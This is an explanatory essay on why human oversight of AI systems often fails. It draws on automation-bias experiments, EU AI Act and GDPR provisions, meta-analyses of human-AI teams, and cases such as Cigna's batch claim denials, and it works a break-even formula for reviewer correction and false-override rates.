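# The limits of human oversight of AI systems, and why testing and performance standards cannot fully repair them

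## What human oversight of an AI system is meant to do

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system while it is in use and have the power to correct, override or stop it. Lawmakers, hospitals, government agencies and companies turn to it when they worry about AI errors, usually in its simplest form, in which a person checks the outputs. The idea is older than AI. Airlines and nuclear plants have long had people supervise automatic machinery, and engineers have spent decades studying how that supervision fails. Whether the check works is an empirical question, and so is how far an organisation can make up for a weak check with testing and performance standards (required levels of measured results, such as a maximum error rate).

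When a hospital scans a patient's head for bleeding in the brain, software may mark suspect regions on the CT images and give a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist looks at the marks and the images and makes the diagnosis. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to define the roles. The software is the model, and the radiologist is the overseer, or more narrowly the reviewer, because she checks outputs one at a time. Together they form the supervised system, and their joint result reaches the patient.

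When the model's output is wrong, the radiologist may correct it or let it through. The share of wrong outputs she corrects is her correction rate, and a wrong output she lets through is a joint failure. She may also change a correct output into a wrong one, which is a false override. Because of false overrides, an accurate model with a bad reviewer can leave patients worse off than the model alone would.

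### Before, during and after the decision

The radiologist in this example reviews each case before anyone acts on it. Lawyers call such a person a "human in the loop", which *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision. A pilot who watches an autopilot and steps in only when something looks wrong is usually called a "human on the loop". Auditors review the system's work later. For example, a senior radiologist might recheck last month's diagnoses while a safety officer looks for drift, a change in the model's performance after deployment caused by changes in its inputs or surroundings.

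Gaube and colleagues think a serious deployment often needs several kinds of oversight at once. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, where developers watch aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, where an officer enforces regulations and contracts. Through systemic and compliance oversight, people can find patterns that nobody could see in a single scan, but too late to help a patient whom the hospital has already sent home.

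Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that people use "oversight" for two things they should distinguish. They reserve "control" for operational measures that are built in beforehand or applied while the system runs to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for work done after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair the damage and give organisations a reason to improve. For example, a fixed limit on the dose an infusion pump can deliver is control, as is a radiologist's required approval before a result goes out, while an audit of last month's scans is oversight.

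Oversight and control are not perfectly distinct. Manheim and Homewood describe "active oversight", in which a person monitors a system in real time, and treat it partly as a way of triggering control. They also concede that a factory line with a human inspector at the end can count either as one system that includes a person or as an automated line under outside oversight, depending on where the managers draw the boundary. In practice, a person who notices a failure prevents nothing unless she also has a working means of stopping it in time.

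Any proposed oversight arrangement can be checked against several conditions. Someone has to be able to detect the failure, which Manheim and Homewood regard as the one indispensable requirement. The system has to be slow enough for a person to intervene, which rules out human oversight of, for example, low-level control of a car's fuel injection. The overseer has to understand what she is looking at. Programmers can test the code that a language model writes into a complex system, but Manheim and Homewood don't think that watching the changes in real time achieves much, because often even the system's own developers don't understand what a change will do. If the plan is to catch errors afterwards, the harm should be reversible, as it often is with a fraudulent bank transfer but not with a haemorrhage that a hospital missed.

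The EU AI Act puts all of this under "human oversight", control included, and that broad sense is the common one.

### What the person is there for

Catching errors is the obvious reason to have a person in the process. Crootof and colleagues, three law professors who say they disagree about how useful humans and algorithms are, list nine reasons, several of which have nothing to do with accuracy.

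The corrective role itself includes several tasks. A person may fix an output that is simply wrong. She may also adjust an output that suits most people but not the person in question. For example, a program that estimates the risk of a treatment might assume that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Or she may counteract a bias, as when lawmakers want a human to verify a face-recognition match because the software makes more mistakes on Black women than on white men.

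Michigan's experience shows the danger of having no human oversight. The state's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS that, with no human involvement, flagged people for fraud, charged them, and started taking their wages and tax refunds if they didn't answer a questionnaire. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44 percent were wrong. That error rate is much lower but still very high, and human review may not account for the whole difference, since the two sets of cases may have differed to begin with.

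Some of the other roles also concern how the system runs. A person can provide resilience by taking over when the automation fails, as a pilot does when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive. A person can also provide friction by deliberately slowing the system down. Regulators could, for example, require a human to approve each high-frequency trade. Finally, a person can serve as an interface between the system and its users.

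Human oversight also has roles that concern the person affected by a decision. Someone refused parole may want reasons, so that he can accept or contest the decision, and a human can at least try to supply them. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Some, particularly in Europe, hold that leaving an important decision about a person entirely to a machine offends his dignity, because it treats him as an object.

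The list also includes less admirable reasons. A "warm body" is there to keep a human in a job, and a "stand-in" is there to show that somebody has done something about the risk. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins.

Holding an overseer accountable for the final decision is fair if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make it. If she doesn't, she becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", which absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the people who built or bought it.

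In practice, human oversight can serve one of these purposes while failing at another. A reviewer who corrects almost nothing may still give a claimant reasons and a named person to complain to. A rule that protects doctors' jobs may harm patients if the doctors' involvement makes the results worse. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely state which role they want the person to play, and without that nobody can tell whether the person is doing any good. Measured error rates can show whether a reviewer corrects mistakes, but not whether a court owes a defendant a human judge.

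### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues use the term "the MABA-MABA trap" for cases where policymakers see a weakness in an algorithm, add a human who has the matching strength, and assume that the strengths of the two will add up. MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", after the lists that engineers once drew up to divide work between people and automation. These lists credit humans with flexibility and an understanding of context, and machines with speed and consistency.

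Combining a human with an AI system causes problems because each changes how the other works. Human slowness can delay a fast system, human bias can make a consistent system less consistent, and a fast, inflexible system can leave the human no room for the informed judgment she was there to provide. Automation also gives people new tasks, and people are known to be bad at some of them, such as staying alert through long stretches in which nothing happens.

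The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain shows how human oversight can fail. The ship's new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode, which seemed sensible. He didn't know that manual mode removed several safeguards and let steering control pass between stations without the helmsmen realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it. The ship turned unexpectedly, seemed impossible to steer, and hit another vessel, killing ten sailors. The Navy found the captain at fault, charged him with homicide, and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

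Accidents like this one, which legal scholars chose to make a point, show that adding human control can make a system worse. They don't show how often it does, and the ship's controls were not AI. Human involvement can also help. For some time, teams of a human and a chess program played better than either did alone. Crootof and colleagues don't object to hoping that a human and a machine will do better together, but they do object to assuming it. They want regulators to regulate the whole system of human and machine, including its interface and the training of its operators.

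### What the law asks

The most detailed legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Paragraph 1 concerns design: people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 2 gives the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the intended use and under foreseeable misuse, and particularly the risks that persist after the Act's other requirements have done their work. Paragraph 3 says that the measures must fit the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider, the organisation that develops the system, may build them in, or it may identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to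 carry out. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it;
- interpret the output correctly;
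- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, which could exempt many of the uses that people worry about most.

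Paragraph 4 of Article 14 lists only abilities and states of mind, and the article does not set a rate at which overseers must correct errors. An overseer who could override the system but never does would arguably satisfy the list, though the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 leaves room for a stricter reading. Legislating awareness of automation bias is especially odd, because a person can know about the bias and still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act places this duty on providers and so does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

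None of these requirements apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as those in hiring or credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI inside regulated products, which would normally include a hospital's scan-reading software, the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives 2 August 2028. The reasons for the delay given in the recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) include the late arrival of the technical standards that tell providers how to comply. The regulation left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but softened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, and now have to take measures to support that literacy.

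Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). Read literally, the word "solely" means that an employer or agency could escape the rule by having a clerk click "approve". European regulators anticipated this, and their guidance asks for human involvement that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

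A 2020 Washington State law allows state and local agencies to use facial recognition in certain circumstances, but only if high-impact decisions are "subject to meaningful human review".

### The assumption in the policies

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that mandate or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by the principle each relies on. Crootof and colleagues overstate his findings when they cite the survey for "over forty" policies in the United States alone, since the set is international and only 23 of the documents are proposed or passed legislation.

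Twenty policies follow the GDPR in restricting "solely" automated decisions. Twelve of these also let people request human review of a decision afterwards, but the request has to come from someone who has already been harmed and may not know they have this right.

Fourteen policies stress human discretion. Ten of these concern risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare, where discretion serves as an answer to critics. The agency behind a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, stressed that supervisors have "full discretion" over which calls to screen in. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, on the understanding that they would use their own discretion.

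The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green finds that none of them defines the word precisely, but he infers that the reviewer is expected to have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on its answer.

Green finds that all three approaches assume people can do the job the policy assigns them. The policies seldom cite evidence for this assumption. When they do mention research on how people work with algorithms, it is mostly to express reservations, typically that people rely too much on the algorithm's advice. Green reads the experiments as showing that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions the policies call for. If he is right, requiring human oversight does some harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and shifts the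 blame for its mistakes to the front-line worker who signed off on them. He wants agencies to produce evidence that the oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

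## Accepting wrong outputs and overruling correct ones

The kind of evidence Green wants has to cover the correct outputs a reviewer overrules as well as the wrong ones she corrects. Whether her review helps depends on how often she does each and on how many outputs are wrong.

Let e be the model's error rate, r the reviewer's correction rate, and f her false-override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that she makes wrong. The error rate of the supervised system is then:

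final error = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)f

The term e(1 − r) stands for the wrong outputs she lets through, and (1 − e)f for the errors she adds.

### A benefits agency's arithmetic

A hypothetical benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a month. A model proposes each decision and a caseworker checks it. The model is wrong 3 percent of the time. The caseworkers correct 40 percent of its errors and wrongly overrule 1 percent of its correct proposals.

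The caseworkers correct 120 of the model's 300 wrong proposals and let 180 through. They also wrongly overrule 97 of the 9,700 correct proposals. The agency ends the month with 277 wrong decisions, an error rate of 2.77 percent. The staff have read 10,000 files and changed 217 decisions, for a net reduction of 23 errors. A manager who counted only the corrections would put the reduction at 120.

Suppose the agency buys a better model, with an error rate of 1 percent, and the caseworkers review its proposals as before. They correct 40 of the 100 wrong proposals and let 60 through, but they also wrongly overrule 99 of the 9,900 correct ones. The total is 159 wrong decisions, or 1.59 percent, which is 59 more than if the agency had accepted every proposal without review.

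The break-even point follows from the formula. Review helps if the final error is lower than e:

e − er + (1 − e)f < e

Subtracting e from both sides leaves (1 − e)f < er. At break-even the two are equal:

er = (1 − e)f

For review to help, the reviewer has to remove more errors than she adds. The two are equal when the model's error rate is e = f/(r + f), which for these caseworkers is about 2.4 percent. If the model's error rate is lower than that, their review adds more errors than it removes. At an error rate of 1 percent, there are 99 correct outputs for every wrong one, so a reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. If she catches 40 percent of errors, she has to spoil fewer than about 4 in every 1,000 correct outputs.

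The formula gives all errors equal weight, but an agency might care more about a wrong refusal that leaves a family unable to pay its rent than about a small overpayment. In the 1 percent case, review would still be worthwhile if the errors caseworkers correct were, on average, at least two and a half times as harmful as the ones they add.

Holding r and f fixed while the model improves is also a simplification, and it probably overstates how well the reviewer performs. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), recruiters read résumés less carefully when they had the better AI.

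### How a reviewer comes to accept a wrong output

Suppose the model recommends refusing a payment to a claimant who is entitled to it under the rules. The caseworker sees this recommendation as soon as she opens the file, so she starts from it and not from the evidence. Psychologists call this anchoring. The first answer a person sees pulls her later judgment towards it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. The researchers had expected this of laypeople, but were surprised to see it so clearly in experienced physicians.

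Once the caseworker has an answer, she looks for less evidence. She might read the payslip that supports the refusal and never open the letter that explains it. Skitka and colleagues, in work on aviation quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about what they have. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

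The model's past record gives a caseworker a reason to relax. If the model is wrong 3 percent of the time, she can approve everything, be right 97 times in 100, and get through her files faster. Deferring to the model is sensible as a habit, but the habit fails when the model is wrong, and the agency employs her to catch those errors.

In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up radiologists' trust in AI suggestions before showing them wrong ones. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists,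 from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

Those drops are very large, but they don't estimate r for any real product, because the experimenters invented the suggestions and made 30 percent of the later ones wrong. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment also can't show how much of their deference came from those suggestions and how much they already had.

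AI outputs are often hard to check, and the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when independent verification is harder, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. But people also follow bad advice on easy tasks. In the experiments of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants sorted images by their proportion of dark and light cells, and almost nobody made mistakes except on the one type of image where a biased AI gave wrong recommendations. In one study of real electrocardiograms, also cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent, this led to heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners that the patient didn't need.

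### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026), published in NEJM AI, reports a trial of physicians whose training might be expected to make them harder for large language models (LLMs) to mislead. The 44 physicians came from several medical institutions in Pakistan, and all had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

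Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference material. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to a control group that got the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

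The main score covered the range of diagnoses a physician considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. It averaged 84.9 percent in the control group and 73.3 percent in the group exposed to the errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the control group and 76.1 percent in the other, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points. The "14 to 18 points" in later citations of the trial combines the adjusted gaps on these two measures.

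The averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. If they cover all six patients, as seems likely, half of the error group's cases came with sound advice. Participants also did not have to look at the advice, and only about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much of the 14-point difference came from good advice helping the control group and how much from bad advice doing harm. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, does provide evidence of harm. Wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below what similar professionals achieved unaided. The trial by Qazi and colleagues also had no untrained group. Its physicians might have done even worse without the course, so the trial shows only that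 the training wasn't enough.

### Overruling the model when it is right

Reviewers also overrule correct outputs. People sometimes distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75 percent of studies on the topic find this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. A hospital or agency would most naturally pick such experts as overseers.

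The same person can show both aversion and automation bias. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment made less effort when the AI's confidence was high, but they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgment. A caseworker with both biases would skim a file because the model's confidence is high, then overrule the model based on that quick reading.

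In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5 percent of cases with AI suggestions and 37.2 percent without. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1 percent on the same cases. The suggestions rarely led clinicians to abandon a correct answer, so the shortfall came mostly from correct suggestions that they didn't adopt. If they saw the same answers that the model gave alone, these figures imply that they were wrong in at least a quarter of the cases where it was right. The clinicians were writing their own diagnoses rather than approving the model's, but a patient would get the wrong result either way.

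Results are similar in ordinary practice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work of doctors. An LLM read their notes during the consultation and raised a red alert when it classified something as incorrect or harmful. The software was checking the clinical officer, the reverse of human oversight, but the officer still made the final decision.

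An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 92 percent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed 19.5 percent of the alerts fully and 57.3 percent partly, and ignored the rest. The panel thought 71.6 percent of the officers' decisions about the alerts were clinically unjustified. Across the whole trial, the LLM improved the quality of the written notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, but the rate of treatment failure within 14 days did not differ significantly between the groups. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that variable engagement with the tool may have weakened its effect on patients.

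Given these results, a reviewer will find the break-even condition hard to meet. An agency that tells its staff to be more sceptical will probably raise r, but it may also raise f, which applies to far more cases.

### Errors that reviewers correct unevenly

A single correction rate can also hide who bears the remaining errors. The benefits agency's 300 wrong proposals might be split evenly between refusals and approvals. If the caseworkers correct 60 percent of the wrong approvals and 20 percent of the wrong refusals, r is still 40 percent, but 120 people wrongly go without a payment and 60 wrongly get one.

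*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, PNAS Nexus) tested whether the direction of an error matters, in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the 5, and others that an algorithm had. The 5 was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved a 2. A checklist beside the exercise showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting.

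The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the proposed 5 would be 3 points off. In the harsh version, teachers were off by an average of 1.39 points when they thought a colleague had proposed the mark and 1.59 points when they thought an algorithm had.

The headline result is that the gap was "22% larger" under the AI label. This figure measures how much less the teachers corrected a mark that was too low when they thought a machine had given it, not how many more errors they missed. It is the estimated effect of the label after statistical adjustment, 0.302 points, as a share of the 1.386-point gap under the human label. The raw difference between the averages is 0.2 points, or about 14 percent. The figure does not cover false overrides, because no teacher saw a correct mark that they could wrongly change.

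In the lenient version the label made no significant difference, with teachers about 1.9 points off under the human label and 1.8 under the AI label. The experiment shows that attributing a mark to an AI makes teachers correct it less when it is too low, but apparently not when it is too high. It doesn't show that unfairly low marks go uncorrected more often than unfairly high ones, because teachers were further off in the lenient version than in the harsh one.

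The reason is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the teachers' belief that the algorithm was competent. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers also gave these ratings after they had given their marks. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

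Under both labels, these professionals remained well over a point off on average, even with the answer practically in front of them. That result has nothing to do with AI, and it may be the more worrying one. Real grading is harder than this task, although a teacher with a real student might take more care than one filling in a survey.

### When people and models do better together

The results of single experiments like these depend heavily on the task and the people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI system performed alone, and how well the two performed together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the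 spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. If the law or ethics requires a person to decide, the agency should compare that person's results with and without the AI, and on average the AI helps. If the agency could run the model by itself and wants to know whether to add a reviewer, it should compare the model with a reviewer to the model alone, which is the comparison used in the break-even formula.

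The loss is an average, and results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In experiments where people did better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was always 73 percent accurate. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI. This was less than the AI achieved by itself, so they must have wrongly overruled at least 5 percent of its correct answers. People classified images of birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors. The researchers guess that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine.

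This is a problem for human oversight as a policy. Agencies usually adopt a model because it is more accurate than their staff, and in those conditions a reviewer tends to make decisions less accurate. But a model that is better on average can still be worse on some recognisable kind of case, and a reviewer who can identify those cases could help with them.

Performance also depended on the type of task. Combinations showed a loss when people chose among fixed options (−0.27), as reviewers typically do, and a gain when people created something such as a text or an image (+0.19), though this gain could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

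The average loss may not hold in every setting or persist over time. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, the results varied enormously, and the participants were often crowdworkers or students. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only the studies from 2022 and 2023. This might mean that people were learning to work with AI or that the tools had improved.

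Newer evidence goes against that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, this time by 0.35. The second figure comes from the 171 of 1,955 results for which researchers had also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data, and humans checked only 30 papers at each step, so individual numbers may be wrong. Still, such errors would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier pattern by chance.

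In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI split the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. People also gained more from AI when it gave an explanation, contrary to the 2024 result. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, because experiments that divide the labour may differ from the rest in other ways.

The evidence on LLMs in medicine is thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies by June 2025, and could pool only two on diagnostic accuracy. Accuracy with the LLM was 1.59 times that of clinicians alone, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which includes both large losses and large gains. Two studies of combined diagnosis and management scores showed a gain of 4.9 percentage points, but the range expected in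 future settings ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. LLMs improved the quality of clinical documents, yet factual error rates stayed at around 26 to 36 percent. In studies that also tested the LLM alone, clinicians using the LLM did not always outperform it.

An abstract posted as HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* summarises 52 clinical studies covering medical AI of all kinds, in which teams rarely got the full benefit of combining clinicians with AI. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. This can be consistent with the research on anchoring, because an anchor pulls people towards the right answer whenever the model is right, and a good model is right most of the time. But clinicians then correct the model less often when it is wrong.

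### The call workers of Allegheny County

The best evidence in favor of human reviewers comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare agency, which stresses the discretion of its staff. Its call workers answer reports of suspected abuse or neglect and recommend whether to investigate. A tool gives them a risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so some of the scores they saw were too high or too low.

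De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had moved towards the tool's scores after the county introduced it, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

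These workers had advantages that the subjects of most experiments lack. They had spoken to the caller and knew the allegation, which the score did not take into account. They could look up the family's history in the county's records, so a wrong input to the tool did not have to mislead them. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment and the physicians in Pakistan, by contrast, had roughly the same image or case description as the machine. The call workers also knew the job, which the county's staff had done before the tool was introduced, and they had the authority to disagree with the tool.

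The study doesn't yield a value of r that another agency could use, because nobody assigned the faulty scores at random, and following wrong scores less often doesn't mean correcting most of them. The fault was also in the data, so a person with access to the records could detect it. The records would have helped less if the tool had misjudged the risk from correct data. Information alone also doesn't make a good reviewer, as the Greek teachers showed with the answers in front of them. The call workers used the information they had, in a job where talking to the caller and looking into the family's past were already part of making the decision.

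## Overseers without the time, information, authority or practice they need

Many overseers lack the advantages that the Allegheny call workers had, or have no time to use them. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally in place but can't exercise independent judgment in practice.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how a human check failed during the Notre-Dame fire of April 2019, a case that involved no AI. The cathedral's alarm system detected the fire and sent the monitoring office the word "fire", without an exact location. To avoid false callouts, French alarms never call the fire brigade automatically, so somebody had to look first. The employee on duty, who was unsupervised and on the third day of the job, phoned a guard, who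 faced a six-minute climb to the attic and went up the stairs of the wrong building. The employee then rang a manager instead of the fire brigade, and couldn't get through. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the brigade. The people who had to confirm the alarm didn't know where to look, had little training, and apparently didn't feel free to call the brigade on their own.

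### Time

An organisation can work out in advance how long its reviewers will have for each case:

minutes per case = (number of reviewers × review minutes per person) ÷ number of cases

Suppose the benefits agency with 10,000 claims a month employs five caseworkers. Each spends six hours a day on review, 20 days a month, for a monthly total of 7,200 minutes. Together they have 36,000 minutes, or 3.6 minutes per claim. If reading a file properly takes 12 minutes, the agency needs 17 caseworkers.

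With only five reviewers, the agency can have them skim all 10,000 files, or read 3,000 properly and let the other 7,000 through. If it picks the 3,000 at random, even perfect reviewers would correct only about 30 percent of the model's errors. The agency probably bought the model to save staff time, and careful review would use up much of that saving.

A case at the American health insurer Cigna shows how little time a review can take. Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used a system called PxDx, in which software compared each diagnosis with a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for the procedure. Doctors then signed off on rejecting the mismatched claims in batches. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests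 for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records.

If doctors had spent five minutes on each denial, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of nearly 80 doctors working full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped design the system, told the reporters that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

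Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a fuller statement that July, Cigna (2023) said the software simply matched codes and was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". The company said it used the software for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, paid the vast majority of the claims it checked this way, and denied less than 1 percent of its total claims through these checks. It also said the checks didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Patients sued, and the company won in part, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

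Neither ProPublica nor Cigna says how many of the denials were wrong. A simple matching rule might be right nearly every time. It was wrong about Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. But if the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctors could not have told the wrong denials from the right ones, and their correction rate must have been close to zero.

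### Information

More time wouldn't have helped Cigna's doctors much if they still had no patient file to read. Suppose a caseworker sees only the model's recommendation to refuse a claim. She can't tell a correct refusal from a wrong one, so on average she will overturn the same share of wrong refusals (r) as of correct ones (f). The break-even error rate, f/(r + f), is then one half, so her review helps only if more than half of the refusals are wrong.

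The same is true of approvals. If 3 percent of the agency's 10,000 proposals were wrong and the caseworkers overturned a tenth of all the proposals at random, they would correct about 30 errors and add about 970, so approving everything would leave fewer errors.

Some errors are visible in the output itself, such as a contradiction in a letter or a dose no doctor would prescribe. To catch other errors, a reviewer needs separate evidence, such as the claimant's payslip or the patient's scan, in a form she can check in the time she has.

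An agency might instead have the model generate explanations for its outputs. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions. They help if following them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and if the person has a reason to scrutinise the output. For example, "income above the limit" is a useful explanation if the caseworker can easily check the payslip, but without access to the payslip it only makes the refusal sound better founded. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a model's citations can similarly lend authority to a conclusion that the cited passages don't support.

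### Authority

The EU AI Act says that a caseworker must be able to override the system's output, but correcting an error can still take her much more work than letting it through. Suppose approving a proposal takes one click, while overriding it takes 15 minutes because she has to write a justification and get a supervisor's signature. At 3.6 minutes per claim, each override takes as long as about four other claims. If her manager counts finished claims, a caseworker who corrects many errors will look slow. At Cigna, the medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

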